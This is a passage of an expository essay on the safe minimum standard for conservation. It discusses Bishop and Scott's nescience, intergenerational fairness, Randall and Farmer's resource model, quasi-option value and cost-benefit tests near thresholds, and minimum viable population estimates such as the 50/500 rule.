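All these methods begin with a complete list of possible outcomes. Bishop and Scott think people never have such a list when they make decisions about species. They call this state of knowledge "nescience": people cannot list all the possible outcomes, know that surprises may come, and have no usable probabilities. Penicillin came from a mould, the heart drug digitalis from foxgloves and the cancer drug taxol from the Pacific yew, and not long before each discovery nobody would have listed it as a possible outcome.

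The difficulty Bishop identified in valuing a loss remains even for known outcomes. To value a possible cancer cure, the analyst would need to know when researchers will find it, how common the cancer will be by then and what other treatments will exist. Bishop and Scott add that the probabilities of the known outcomes must sum to one minus the probability of a surprise, and that nobody can estimate the chance of something nobody has thought of.

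The economist Charles Perrings proposed a partial remedy in 1991. Officials would use ordinary averages for the effects they understand and add the largest loss they find believable for the rest. If a factory's pollution would wipe out a freshwater clam, for example, they might add the full value of a possible cancer treatment to the average expected damage to fishing. Researchers have in fact studied North American clams because they rarely get cancer. Bishop and Scott object that what people find believable changes as they learn, so a cost based on today's beliefs gives too little weight to keeping options open.

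Bishop and Scott turn to the American social scientist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality rather than to minimax loss, which requires a complete list of possible outcomes. Simon held that people cannot solve most real problems in full, so they build a simplified model and act sensibly within it, often by a rule of thumb. Bishop and Scott suggest the safe minimum standard as such a rule. Markets and cost-benefit analysis would govern everyday business, and the standard would take over when that business threatened the survival of a species.

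Bishop and Scott offer this as a suggestion, and they admit that they have described the problem of nescience without solving it. Surprises can favour development as well as conservation, since an unforeseen drought might make a reservoir in the valley essential. But people can usually build the reservoir later, while they cannot bring the species back. The case for this rule of thumb over others therefore depends on irreversibility as well as ignorance. Success in practice is another reason to trust a rule of thumb, and Bishop and Scott propose computer simulations to compare the results of different rules.

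### Who should pay for caution?

The cost of preservation falls at first on people alive today, and ignorance about the future does not determine who should bear it. Bishop, and later Bishop and Scott, ask how much it is fair for the living to give up so that later people face less uncertainty. Bishop and Scott want economists to treat the standard as a "soft constraint". An economist would assume that every threatened species must stay above its floor, calculate what that would cost, and give the public the figure as the price of sparing later generations the uncertainty. The public would then decide whether the sacrifice is fair.

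Many economists doubt that people alive today owe future generations such a sacrifice. Incomes have risen for two centuries, so people a century from now will probably be much richer, and the sacrifice would benefit them at the expense of a poorer generation. Bishop and Scott answer that gross domestic product exaggerates progress, because it counts spending on prisons and pollution clean-up as gains and leaves out damage to nature. They add that nobody knows how long growth will last. Both points are fair, but people could still be far richer in a century even after correcting for these problems.

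A better answer is that rich descendants can replace a bridge but not an extinct bird. Randall (1994), an economist at Ohio State University, observes in *Making Sense of Sustainability* that a strong economy tends to increase the demand for preserving particular species and places, so if the optimists are right about growth, later generations will want these things more than we do. Randall also warns against holding back development so much that present and future people are both worse off. The growth objection is therefore strong only against sacrifices for things that money can replace.

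It is stronger still where the people who bear the cost are poor today. Seidl and Tisdell cite the German economist Ulrich Hampicke, who asked for whom the cost of conservation is unacceptable. Hampicke had in mind conflicts in developing countries, where a family may clear forest because it has no other land. He argued that a fairer distribution of wealth would often make the cost bearable, so that what Seidl and Tisdell quote him as calling a sacrifice for future generations is really a claim for redistribution among the living. This is a good reason not to abandon a floor merely because the wrong people bear its cost. But if the redistribution never comes, enforcing the floor still takes the family's land. Hampicke's argument therefore supports a floor only if it comes with payments to those who bear its cost.

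### The living as trustees

Antony Scott looked for a standard of fairness in the American law of trusts. A trustee manages property for someone else, often a child or a person not yet born. Courts expect more caution from a trustee than from an owner, and a trustee cannot defend a loss by showing that a sensible businessman would have taken the same risk. Bishop and Scott quote the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, which held in 1950 that a trustee's main duty is to preserve the assets and keep the principal safe. Future generations resemble the beneficiaries of a trust because they cannot speak for themselves when others decide for them. Scott reasons that if the living hold the earth in trust, they should put conserving what they inherited ahead of the fastest possible growth.

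The analogy explains why a gamble that would be reasonable with our own property may be wrong with someone else's, which neither game could show. It is less exact about what to preserve. An ordinary trust begins when someone hands over defined property on stated terms, and nobody did this with the earth. A trustee must also be impartial between present and later beneficiaries, and the living are beneficiaries as well as trustees. Trustees may usually sell one asset to buy another, such as a farm to buy government bonds, provided the fund as a whole stays sound. The analogy therefore supports care with the whole inheritance, but it supports protecting a particular species only if nothing else could take its place.

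### A floor that rival moral theories could accept

In 1995 Randall and his colleague Michael Farmer defended the standard by arguing that people with rival moral theories could all accept it, rather than by deriving it from one theory.

Utilitarians judge a policy by how far it satisfies people's preferences overall, and they could accept a floor as protection against heavy losses that ordinary calculations miss. Contractarians look for arrangements everyone could consent to, and people who did not know which generation they would be born into might well insist on a floor. Followers of Immanuel Kant hold that some things have a dignity above any price, and they may count species among them. Kant also distinguished what duty requires from sacrifices that go beyond it, which allows for a limit on cost. In Randall and Farmer's example, giving up 90 cents' worth of biodiversity for a dollar's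 worth of ground beef is a gain under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but their floor rules out routine trades of this kind.

The National Academies' *Different Ways of Thinking about Value* reports the argument that different moral theories can support the same standard, but notes that they are likely to disagree about which species and habitats deserve protection and when the sacrifice becomes too great. A Kantian might defend a snail that nobody wants or needs, while a utilitarian would ask what people would pay to keep it. A contractarian might accept the standard only if the landowner received compensation. All three could endorse "a floor with exceptions" even if one meant 50 birds and another 5,000. Their agreement is still useful because it makes the standard harder to dismiss as one group's morality, but it doesn't establish what minimum an official should set.

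Critics also found the standard inconsistent. They asked why a government should stop weighing costs and benefits when deciding about the last marsh if that is the right way to decide about a car park. Farmer and Randall (1998), in *The Rationality of a Safe Minimum Standard*, answer that the usual measure of social welfare may be incomplete. Citizens who disagree about morality can then accept that measure for most purposes and still agree to suspend it when a loss would be irreversible. Margolis and Nævdal deny that the standard needs this defence, since under certain conditions maximising welfare already requires a minimum level of conservation.

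The philosopher Bryan Norton and the economist Michael Toman gave the compromise a definite structure in *Sustainability* (1997). They concentrate on whether people can reverse a loss and whether anything can substitute for what they lose. Their two-tier scheme leaves choices with small or short-lived effects, such as felling a plantation that will grow back, to markets and ordinary regulation. Choices with large and irreversible effects, such as draining the last marsh, go to public deliberation, where the safe minimum standard is the main option to consider.

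Readers of the scheme differ on how firm the standard is in the upper tier. Seidl and Tisdell stress that everyday economic considerations must not override it, while Bishop and Scott think the deliberation could still end in a decision against the species. The boundary between the tiers is also open to dispute. In Resources for the Future's *The Difficulty in Defining Sustainability*, Toman describes it as a line society draws between moral duties to preserve nature and free trade-offs among resources. A developer will say his project belongs with the plantation, and its opponents will say it belongs with the marsh. They may be unable to settle the matter without knowledge that no one has.

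### Why a limit on sacrifice raises the floor

Randall and Farmer's most useful argument concerns timing. Randall's 1994 paper sets out an early version of their model, which has five assumptions.

1. Each generation inherits a stock of a renewable resource, uses part of it and leaves the rest to regrow.
2. Regrowth is weak when little is left, stronger when more is left, and then levels off.
3. Regrowth is uncertain, but people know the least that will grow back from any given amount.
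4. Each generation must use a certain minimum to escape extreme deprivation, because manufactured goods can replace the resource only in part.
5. No generation has a duty to go below that minimum for the sake of later ones.

In this invented example, the minimum is 20 units.

| Amount left to regrow | Next generation's inheritance, as expected | Next generation's inheritance, worst case |
|---|---|---|
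| 20 | 20 | 12 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | 80 | 60 |
| 60 | 100 | 80 |

A generation that leaves 40 units ensures that the resource survives, because even in the worst case the next generation inherits 40. But that generation could then use none of it without running it down. Randall calls this level a safe minimum standard of preservation. If a generation leaves 60 units, the next inherits at least 80, so it can use its 20 units and leave 60 again, and each later generation can do the same. Randall calls this higher level a safe minimum standard of conservation and argues that society should adopt it as the floor.

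Suppose the first generation inherits only 70 units and the worst case keeps occurring. It uses its 20 and leaves 50, which grows to 60. The second generation uses 20 and leaves 40, which stays at 40. The third uses 20 and leaves 20, which shrinks to 12, so the fourth inherits less than it needs. The first generation could have prevented this by using 10 units instead of 20, but the second would have had to use nothing. Even if the third had used nothing, the stock would only have stayed at 40.

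Under the fifth assumption, none of these people did wrong, because each generation took only what it needed. The mistake came earlier, when someone let the inheritance fall below 80. Randall concludes that conservation should start while it requires only modest sacrifices. Farmer and Randall add that a society with less tolerance for sacrifice has to act sooner. In the example, people who could live on 10 units for one generation could recover from an inheritance of 70, but people who need 20 could not.

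The cost cap is a reason here for a higher floor, even though it looks like a loophole in the standard. If people will abandon a species or a fishery once saving it becomes intolerably expensive, those who want to keep it must prevent the cost from getting that high. This is also a better reason for acting early than Ciriacy-Wantrup's observation that early action is cheap, because it explains why later generations could not be blamed for giving up.

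The model fits resources that people need for a decent life, such as soil, water or a staple fishery, much better than it fits most single species, which people do not need in this way. Randall acknowledges that technology that provides substitutes would lower the minimum of 20 units, and the floor with it. The third assumption is the hardest to accept, because it requires someone to know the worst possible rate of regrowth, which nobody knows under nescience.

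No contract can bind a generation to maintain the minimum standard for people who will live centuries later. Randall sees the standard as a commitment that a society may make for ethical reasons and could abandon at any time, which gives conservationists another reason to keep its cost low. Some societies may already have fallen too far below the minimum to recover on their own, however much they are willing to give up. Randall suggests that richer societies could pay for their recovery.

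## Would a careful cost-benefit analysis reach the same answer?

Most environmental economists never adopted the safe minimum standard (SMS). Bishop and Scott summed up these economists' attitude as "Who needs the SMS?" and explained the reasoning behind it. If extinction might cause large losses, an analyst can count them among the costs of development. If people dislike uncertainty, or could learn something useful by waiting, the analyst can put a value on that too. These economists see fairness between generations as a question to settle outside economics, like any other question of who gets what. Once a cost-benefit analysis includes these costs and values, a separate rule seems unnecessary.

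Ciriacy-Wantrup was closer to this view than some of his followers. He accepted the greatest net benefit to society as the theoretical ideal, and Bishop and Scott quote him as saying that the standard is in many cases "the most practical approximation of the social optimum". If he was right, the rule and a careful analysis should usually agree, and the rule is mainly useful in the cases where they disagree.

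### Three tests for the same plant

In the insurance game, keeping the plant costs x, or $10 million, and losing it costs y, or $300 million, if the disease comes. Minimax loss and minimax regret compare these sums without using the probability of the disease, p, but cost-benefit analysis depends on it. Letting the plant die out costs p × $300 million on average, while keeping it costs $10 million whether or not the disease comes. Keeping the plant is therefore the better choice when p is above 10/300, or about 3.3 per cent.

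| Test | Favours keeping the plant when | Highest acceptable cost if y is 300 | Value of p that gives the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax loss | x is below y | 300 | 100% |
| Minimax regret | x is below y/2 | 150 | 50% |
| Expected loss | x is below p × y | 300 × p | Whatever the evidence suggests |

Anyone who follows a minimax rule acts as if p had a fixed value. The regret limit of y/2 equals p × y when p is one half, so a person who minimises regret acts as if the disease had an even chance of coming. A person who minimises the worst loss acts as if the disease were certain to come, which is how Margolis and Nævdal describe the minimax strategy. A mainstream economist will object that both values are arbitrary, because no evidence about the disease can change them.

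The expected-loss test also works in the lottery game, where the disease is certain and p is the chance that the plant holds the cure. Keeping the plant costs x plus (1 − p) × y on average, and letting it go costs y, so the plant is again worth keeping when x is below p × y. An economist who uses probabilities therefore gets the same rule in both games and avoids the conflict that led Palmini to adopt the regret criterion.

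The choice of test matters less when protection is cheap. If keeping the plant costs 1 instead of 10, the expected-loss test requires a probability of only 0.33 per cent, while at a cost of 200 it requires 67 per cent. Bishop argued in 1978 that the lower the cost of preservation, the more likely the benefits are to exceed it, even if nobody can measure them. On this reading, his cost cap is a rough cost-benefit test for cases where only the costs are known.

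The tests still give different answers for a plant that is cheap to save and very unlikely to matter. If the chance of the disease is one in a thousand, extinction costs $300,000 on average. Saving the plant costs $10 million, so a cost-benefit analyst would let it go extinct, but both minimax rules favour saving it in the insurance game.

### What waiting is worth

A government can also wait before deciding whether to keep the plant for ever or lose it for ever. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an analysis that ignores this option is biased towards development. Such an analysis leaves out quasi-option value, which Bishop defines as the extra value of not taking an irreversible step when new information about the outcomes will become available.

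Suppose clearing the valley now would earn $10 million, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the plant holds a cure worth $300 million. Waiting ten years would reduce the profit from clearing to $7 million. With all sums in present values, the options compare as follows.

1. **Clear now.** The company earns 10, and society loses 2 per cent of 300, or 6, on average. The net gain is 4.
2. **Never clear.** The net gain is 0, counting the cure as something society already has.
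3. **Wait ten years and learn nothing.** The company can then earn 7 at an average loss of 6, for a net gain of 1.
4. **Wait ten years while chemists test the plant.** There is a 98 per cent chance that they find nothing and the company clears the valley for a profit of 7. There is a 2 per cent chance that they find the cure and the valley stays as it is. The average gain is 0.98 × 7, or 6.86.

Clearing the valley at once has an expected value of 4. Waiting has an expected value of 1 without the chemists' research and 6.86 with it, so the company should wait only if the chemists are doing the research. The quasi-option value is the amount the research adds to the value of waiting, 6.86 − 1, or 5.86. All of it comes from the one case in fifty where the research prevents a clearance that would have earned 7 and destroyed 300.

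The calculation in this example uses plain averages, so it doesn't assume that anyone is averse to risk. Bishop notes that quasi-option value is positive for a rational person whatever their attitude to risk. Option value, an older idea, is the premium that people might pay to make sure something stays available, and economists found that it could be negative even for people who dislike risk.

Quasi-option value explains much of the intuition behind the safe minimum standard, but it justifies only a delay, which ends when the chemists report that the plant is useless. Quasi-option value is zero if nobody will test the plant or if no result could change the decision. And if waiting cost about $6 million instead of $3 million, clearing at once would be better. The analyst also needs figures for the probability and the value of the cure, and in 1977 Bishop wrote that economists had no method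 for measuring quasi-option value.

Later economists borrowed methods for this from finance, where an option is a right to buy or sell something later. *Optimal management of biodiversity preservation* (2024) applies these "real options" methods to a producer, such as a farmer, who grows the more valuable of two species and decides whether to keep paying to maintain the other. The values of both species fluctuate randomly. The reserve species is worth maintaining while it has a fair chance of becoming the more valuable one, and the producer abandons it when its relative value falls too low. Greater risk makes the producer keep both species longer, because a value that fluctuates widely is more likely to recover.

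The result changes if the producer doesn't trust the odds. Economists call a dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion, and the model represents it by giving extra weight to bad outcomes. In one simulation, a producer who trusts the odds keeps both species in about 44 per cent of the possible combinations of their values. The share falls to 26 per cent with mild ambiguity aversion and 16 per cent with stronger aversion. These are proportions of a diagram, not of real species. The share falls because an ambiguity-averse producer expects the reserve species to gain value more slowly and sees less chance of a large rise, so he gives up on it sooner.

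Ambiguity aversion also makes subsidies less effective. In another simulation, a 20 per cent subsidy cut the range of cases in which the producer abandons a species from about 31 to 17 per cent. When the producer was ambiguity-averse, the same subsidy reduced that range by only 2.4 per cent.

This seems to contradict the theorists who argued that distrust of the odds justifies caution about extinction. The difference lies in what the decision-maker fears. The farmer, as in the lottery game, fears spending money on a species that never pays, so caution discourages conservation. For a government that fears losing something vital, the same caution would favour conservation. The paper predicts that the general public, who see extinction as a loss, will want more conservation than producers do, and it recommends one policy for production and another for conservation. Anyone who defends the safe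 minimum standard on the grounds of ambiguity aversion therefore has to say whose aversion they mean.

### The benefit of the doubt

John Krutilla, who led a programme on natural environments at Resources for the Future, worked with Fisher on how to apply cost-benefit analysis when some values can't be measured. Bishop sets out their argument that the measured benefits of preservation are usually too low because they leave out option value, quasi-option value and existence value. Existence value is the satisfaction people get from knowing, for example, that the blue whale is alive, even if they never expect to see one.

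Their other two reasons concern how analysts measure costs and benefits. Analysts usually ask what people would pay to keep a species. If people have a right to the species, analysts should instead ask what they would accept to give it up, which is generally more. Technology also matters. Inventors can replace the oil under a nesting ground with solar power, which serves households just as well, but they can't easily replace the sight of the bird. That sight should therefore become more valuable relative to oil as the economy grows.

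Krutilla and Fisher therefore recommended three steps.

1. Work out whether the development pays when the environment is left out of the account. They found several schemes that failed even this test.
2. If it pays, compare the gain with whatever benefits of preservation the analyst can measure. In their study of Hells Canyon these were large enough to outweigh the gain from development.
3. If the gain is still larger, give preservation the benefit of the doubt, and approve the development only if it remains very attractive.

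Suppose the valley would earn $10 million as farmland and has a measurable value of $7 million to walkers and anglers. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour clearing it by $3 million. Under the third step, the analyst would have to judge whether the unmeasured values are likely to total less than $3 million. Bishop observed that one can restate this advice as choosing preservation unless its measurable social costs are unacceptably large, which is very close to the wording of his own rule.

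The two rules still differ. Krutilla and Fisher consider a cost too large when it would in all probability exceed the full benefits of preservation. Bishop instead asks how much one generation should give up to spare later ones an uncertain loss. If a government were nearly sure that an obscure snail was worth less than the cost of saving it, but could easily bear that cost, Krutilla and Fisher would let the snail go extinct and Bishop would save it.

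Krutilla also took part in the first published dispute over Bishop's article. In 1979 he and V. Kerry Smith wrote a comment on it, and Bishop replied. Margolis and Nævdal credit Smith and Krutilla with finding plausible circumstances in which letting a species die out is clearly better than applying the standard. In their account, Bishop responded to such cases by saying that society should abandon the standard when its cost is "intolerably" high. He had already included a similar condition in 1978, so the reply mostly clarified his position.

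### What is one more species worth?

The expected-loss test needs an estimate of what extinction costs. Bishop and Scott regard the work of Simpson and Craft as by far the most rigorous attempt to produce one up to the late 1990s. In a 1996 paper, Simpson and Craft estimated that a marginal species, meaning one more species when all the others still exist, is worth about $33,000 as a source of new medicines. Many would call their assumptions generous, including the discount rate of 3 per cent.

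They also estimated that losing a quarter of the world's species would cost $111 billion in present value, or about 0.01 per cent of projected gross world product. That projection must cover output over all future years, because $111 billion was a much larger share of any single year's output in the 1990s.

These figures are low because there are so many species. Simpson and Craft compared this to the paradox of diamonds and water, in which water is essential but cheap because it is abundant. Drug companies have millions of species to test, so losing one will rarely deprive them of a medicine. If these figures covered everything a species is worth, the standard would be very hard to defend on grounds of cost and benefit. Spending $10 million to keep a plant would cost about 300 times the expected loss of $33,000, which is equivalent to a chance of about one in 9,000 of losing $300 million.

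Much depends on the assumption that one drug can easily replace another. Simpson and Craft defended it by arguing that even a vastly better drug usually displaces some existing product, and that aspirin, though no cure for AIDS, relieves some of the symptoms. Bishop and Scott reply that the existence of aspirin would be little comfort to an AIDS patient. Medical researchers evidently also see a need for migraine and arthritis drugs other than aspirin.

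Craft and Simpson tested the assumption in 1999 by repeating the analysis with a second model of competition that doesn't require close substitutes. They concluded that the value of a marginal species "remains both model-dependent and parameter specific". This is the most damaging point against the $33,000 because it comes from the people who calculated it. Bishop and Scott add that economists lacked the evidence to choose between the models.

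The estimate also covers only medicines. It leaves out crop breeding, energy and the role of species in keeping soil fertile and water clean. Advances in biotechnology could lower the estimate if chemists learn to design drugs without natural models, or raise it if they learn to make more use of genes. In the second case, species may become scarce, as land did in the New World after seeming inexhaustible to the first settlers.

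Bishop and Scott also object to the percentage. AIDS had only a modest effect on gross world product, yet governments treated it as a grave problem because it badly harmed the people who had it. The size of a loss depends on how many people suffer and how badly, and a share of world output shows neither. Discounting obscures the harm further, because at 3 per cent a year, a dollar's worth of medicine for someone a century from now counts as five cents today.

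These objections don't show that the true value is high. Bishop and Scott claim only that large losses remain possible and very uncertain, which is fair. But after Simpson and Craft's work, defenders of the standard could no longer rely on penicillin and the Pacific yew to show that any given species is probably worth saving. They had to argue that the figure leaves something out, or that a small chance of a very large loss deserves more weight than an average gives it.

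### Optimising near a threshold

Marginal values help economists assess small, separate losses, but some damage comes all at once, as when a small increase in use causes a fishery or a lake to collapse. In 1994, Charles Perrings and David Pearce asked whether economists can still calculate the best level of use in such cases. Seidl and Tisdell summarise their answer.

Suppose each boat in a fishery earns $2 million and does $0.5 million of damage to other people's catches, but the forty-first boat would destroy the breeding stock, at a cost of $100 million. Economists normally look for the point where the gain from one more boat equals the damage it does. This fishery has no such point, because the damage jumps from $0.5 million to $100 million without ever equaling $2 million. Each of the first 40 boats adds $1.5 million of net benefit and the next would cause a large loss, so the best fleet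 is 40 boats.

That advice is sound only if the number 40 is exact, which it rarely is. Perrings and Pearce concluded that ordinary economic objectives cannot justify the measures needed to protect a threshold. Those measures rest instead on "a judgement about the socially acceptable margin of safety", which they considered essentially ethical. They would have the government set the total limit and let the market allocate fishing within it.

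Their conclusion is too strong if the analyst has even rough odds for where the threshold lies. If the collapse is equally likely to come with any boat from the thirty-first to the fiftieth, each boat in that range adds a one-in-twenty chance of losing 100, or an average loss of 5, for a gain of 1.5. The best fleet is therefore 30 boats, and ordinary optimisation has produced a safety margin without any ethical judgement about safety. But the margin disappears if the loss from collapse is less than 30, because the best fleet is then 50 boats, which is certain to destroy the fishery.

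Margolis and Nævdal examined whether someone who simply maximises net benefit would make the same choice as a safe minimum standard when a resource changes over time. A lake polluted with fertiliser fits their model. The lake is safe as long as the stock of fertiliser stays below a certain level, the risk threshold. Above it, there is some chance each year that the lake will collapse for good, and the chance grows with the stock. Crossing the threshold does no harm in itself. A safe minimum standard holds the stock at the threshold.

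In their model he would, if the yearly damage from a collapse, A, is at least

C + m × r(r + δ)/λ

where C is the yearly cost of holding the lake at the threshold, m is the saving from letting in one more tonne, r is the discount rate, δ is the share of the fertiliser that the lake clears each year, and λ is the amount that each tonne above the threshold adds to the yearly chance of collapse. An invented case shows where the condition comes from. Let C be $10 million, m $2 million, r 3 per cent, δ 7 per cent and λ 0.1 percentage points.

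1. Letting in one more tonne saves 2 today.
2. A collapse would cost A − 10 a year, because farmers would no longer have to hold back their fertiliser. For ever, at 3 per cent, that is worth (A − 10)/0.03 today.
3. The extra tonne adds 0.001 to the chance of this loss in the first year. The effect fades as the lake clears and later years count for less, so the total is the first year's figure divided by 0.03 + 0.07, or ten times as much.
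4. If A is 16, the expected loss is 0.001 × 200 × 10 = 2, which exactly cancels the saving. If A is larger, the extra tonne isn't worth it.

With λ ten times smaller, the collapse would have to cost 70 a year instead of 16. As λ approaches zero, the required cost grows without limit. When risk begins very gradually, the best policy therefore always goes slightly past the threshold, however steeply the risk rises later, because the first step past it saves money and adds almost no risk.

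This defence of the safe minimum standard uses the mainstream's own terms and needs little information. An official who is sure that A is at least 16 and that each tonne adds at least 0.1 points doesn't need to know either figure exactly. Margolis and Nævdal regard this as true Knightian uncertainty, because the official has a lower bound for the probability of a catastrophe but no estimate of the probability itself.

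They also consider a threshold whose position is unknown. They treat the risk as starting at the lowest level where the threshold might be, and say that the results then follow as before. Whether the results do follow depends on how the risk begins. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 tonnes, and each tonne beyond it adds 0.1 points of risk. At 101 tonnes, there is only a 1 per cent chance that the lake has passed the threshold, and if it has, it has passed it by half a tonne on average. The first tonne above 100 therefore adds 0.0005 points, not 0.1. Because the risk begins gradually, a strict optimiser would go somewhat beyond 100 tonnes. He would stop at 100 only if the risk jumped as soon as the stock crossed the true threshold and the damage were large enough.

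Ciriacy-Wantrup designed his margin for cases where the threshold is unknown, so this difference between the two approaches is real, though it may be small in practice. Margolis and Nævdal point out that finding the exact optimum takes more information than checking whether the standard is optimal, and that the optimum may lie close to the standard. If so, the research needed to find the optimum could cost more than it saves, and a government would do better to adopt the standard.

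### A signal to look more closely

If the safe minimum standard and a careful cost-benefit analysis so often agree, the standard may be most useful for identifying which cases need careful analysis. Randall proposed in 1991 that governments decide environmental questions by costs and benefits, within limits set by the standard, and Rolfe (1994) started from this proposal. In *Ulysses Revisited*, Rolfe (1995) argued that the standard and cost-benefit analysis rest on the same preferences in society and can lead to the same results. He suggested using the standard to flag cases that deserve a more thorough study of costs and benefits.

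Rolfe justified the flag itself on cost-benefit grounds, because better decisions can be worth more than the trouble of applying the rule. Suppose a quick appraisal wrongly approves one in fifty of the projects that threaten a species, at a loss of $300 million each time, and a full study costing $1 million would catch the mistake. Studying every such project would then cost $1 million per project and prevent an average loss of $6 million.

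Crowards (1998), in *Safe Minimum Standards*, likewise treats the rule as a supplement to cost-benefit analysis, with more emphasis on protection where irreversible thresholds are in danger of being crossed. According to Seidl and Tisdell, he saw it as a way to include matters that analysts might overlook, or to measure the full costs and benefits of each alternative.

Seidl and Tisdell reply that this is the reverse of what Ciriacy-Wantrup intended. In a 1961 paper on water management, he proposed keeping enough dissolved oxygen in a river for fish to stay healthy. He recommended this "fishy" standard partly because it spared officials the hardest part of cost-benefit analysis, putting a money value on cleaner water. It therefore makes little sense to treat the standard as a signal to begin that valuation. Farmer and Randall also think the standard should do more than prompt a closer look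 at uncertainty, because they doubt the measure of welfare that the closer look would use.

Rolfe's proposal is sensible where study can resolve the uncertainty, as the chemists' work might in the valley. It saves money on routine decisions and lets economists keep their method. It can lead to a different decision from Bishop's rule when a study leaves people knowing little more than before. An analyst who used the standard only to flag decisions for study would then rely on his best estimate, and might approve clearing the valley because the expected gain was slightly larger. Bishop's rule would protect the plant unless the company could show that keeping it was intolerably costly.

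## How is the floor set when the threshold is unknown?

Bishop's rule protects a species as long as it stays above its floor, so someone has to set the floor before anyone can apply the rule. For the marsh birds, an official could choose a number, such as 900 adults; a condition, such as a minimum depth of water in spring; or a practice, such as no drainage during the nesting season. Each is a way to stay out of the critical zone, where further decline may become irreversible, without knowing exactly where that zone begins.

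### A number with a probability attached

Biologists have done the most to quantify the floor. In 1981 the American ecologist Mark Shaffer defined a minimum viable population as the smallest isolated population with a 99 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years despite natural catastrophes and chance variation in births, deaths, genes and the environment. Flather, Hayward and colleagues (2011), in *Minimum viable populations*, note that Shaffer chose his two figures "tentatively and arbitrarily", because the acceptable level of risk is a social as well as a scientific question. Later biologists mostly settled for a 95 per cent chance over 50 to 100 years.

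A 95 per cent chance of survival over a century is a much weaker standard than Shaffer's. If the risk is the same every year, it allows about a one in 2,000 chance of extinction each year, compared with about one in 100,000 under Shaffer's figures, so the same population could meet the weaker standard and fail Shaffer's.

The definition needs a probability and a period because no population is completely safe. Tremblay (2026), in *Stochastic extinction*, explains that a population that only holds steady will eventually die out by chance, and that even one that grows on average may be wiped out by a run of bad years. The risk rises as numbers fall, but it doesn't begin at any particular number. Margolis and Nævdal thought it would be manageable to find a limit within which the probability of catastrophe is zero. That may be possible for the acidity of a lake, but the floor for a population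 can only mark the point where the risk becomes more than people will accept.

The National Academies' *Making ESA Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (1995), on the United States Endangered Species Act, recommended defining risk as the chance of extinction within a stated time, so that officials could apply the same standard and critics could dispute it. The period must also be long enough to account for reproduction, because keeping old adults alive can improve a population's chances over ten years even if it has stopped producing young.

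### How a viability analysis works

Biologists usually estimate a minimum viable population with a simulation called a population viability analysis. The following example applies one to the marsh birds, with invented results.

1. Field workers ring birds and record how many survive and breed each year. From these records they estimate the average rates and how much the rates vary between years.
2. Modellers write a program that moves the flock forward one year at a time. Good and bad years come at random, and so do individual births and deaths. The program can also include rare disasters and the weaker offspring of related parents.
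3. The modellers choose a period and define extinction. *Population viability analysis of the endangered Dupont's Lark Chersophilus duponti in Spain* used a period of 50 years and treated the species as extinct once at least one sex had disappeared.
4. They run the program many times from the same starting number, 500 times in the lark study, and count the runs that end in extinction.
5. They repeat this with other starting numbers. Suppose 110 of the 500 runs end in extinction when the flock starts at 200 birds, 45 when it starts at 400, and 25 when it starts at 600. The risks are 22, 9 and 5 per cent, so the minimum viable population at the 95 per cent standard is 600.

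The floor should be higher than 600, because 600 is only an estimate. More runs would make the 5 per cent more precise, but they would not correct a wrong survival rate. Short records are a common source of error. A five-year study will probably miss the worst drought in fifty years, which makes the flock look safer than it is. Flather and colleagues found that in an influential analysis of 102 vertebrate species, biologists had followed half the populations for less than two generations.

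They also compared separate estimates for the same species that other researchers had adjusted to a common standard. The nine estimates for the grizzly bear ranged from 395 to 44,259. Some of this spread is real, because populations in poor habitat must be larger to be safe. But an official with only one of the nine studies would not know how well it applied to the bears he managed.

Flather and colleagues think viability analysis is better suited to comparing plans than to setting targets. If the model's survival rate is wrong, it is wrong for both predator control and new habitat, so the model may still show correctly which of them reduces the risk more. An official can use that comparison to help choose how to protect the birds, but not to decide how many are enough.

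### Fifty, 500 or 5,000?

Because most species lack good records, biologists have looked for a single number that would work for all of them. The best-known proposal is the 50/500 rule, which the geneticist Ian Franklin put forward in 1980. Under this rule, an isolated population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term, and at least 500 to keep its ability to adapt in the long term.

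Effective size is the size of an ideal population, with random mating, that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. If 10 males and 90 females breed, the effective size of these 100 animals is 4 × 10 × 90 / (10 + 90), or 36, because all the offspring come from only ten fathers. *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* (Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case in which a breed of nearly 700 horses had an effective size of about two dozen, mainly because breeders favoured a few stallions.

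In each generation, a population loses a share of its genetic diversity equal to one divided by twice its effective size, or 1 per cent at an effective size of 50 and 0.1 per cent at 500. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an average ratio of effective size to head count of 0.10 to 0.11 across 102 species, so an effective size of 500 means roughly 5,000 animals. The ratio varies a great deal between species, as the horses show.

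Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014) argued in *50/500 rules need upward revision to 100/1000* that both figures should double. According to *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees in Guinea-Bissau, the higher short-term figure is meant to limit the loss of fitness from inbreeding to 10 per cent over five generations. Frankham and his co-authors thought the evidence might justify still higher numbers. They also wanted to double the population thresholds in one criterion of the Red List, the international register of threatened species.

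Other biologists objected to basing the floor on genetics at all. In *Genetics and Demography in Biological Conservation*, Lande (1988) argued that birth and death rates usually matter sooner than genetics. Scientific panels advised managers of the northern spotted owl and the red-cockaded woodpecker to abandon simple genetic rules. Woodpecker numbers in Texas's national forests were falling by about 10 per cent a year. At that rate, a population of 5,000 would fall below 500 in 22 years, regardless of its genetic diversity.

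In a separate line of work, Lochran Traill and colleagues reviewed viability analyses and concluded that populations need at least 5,000 adults, whatever the species. Flather and colleagues re-examined the data behind this claim. In one of the main studies, which covered 1,198 populations, the median minimum viable population was 1,181. When they kept only the populations that were roughly stable, the median fell to 355. The higher median came partly from populations that were already collapsing, for which almost no starting number would be safe.

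Flather and colleagues also gave examples of how little population size alone explains. The marbled murrelet, a seabird of the Pacific coast, was endangered with around 10,000 birds, while the Puerto Rican parrot was increasing with fewer than 100. The passenger pigeon, now extinct, had numbered between 3 and 5 billion. Yet Flather and colleagues suspected that long-term survival would take thousands of individuals, spread over several populations. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether an official may apply 5,000 to a species that nobody has studied, and less about the likely size of a safe population. Flather and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a single figure leaves out the differences that decide whether a population survives.

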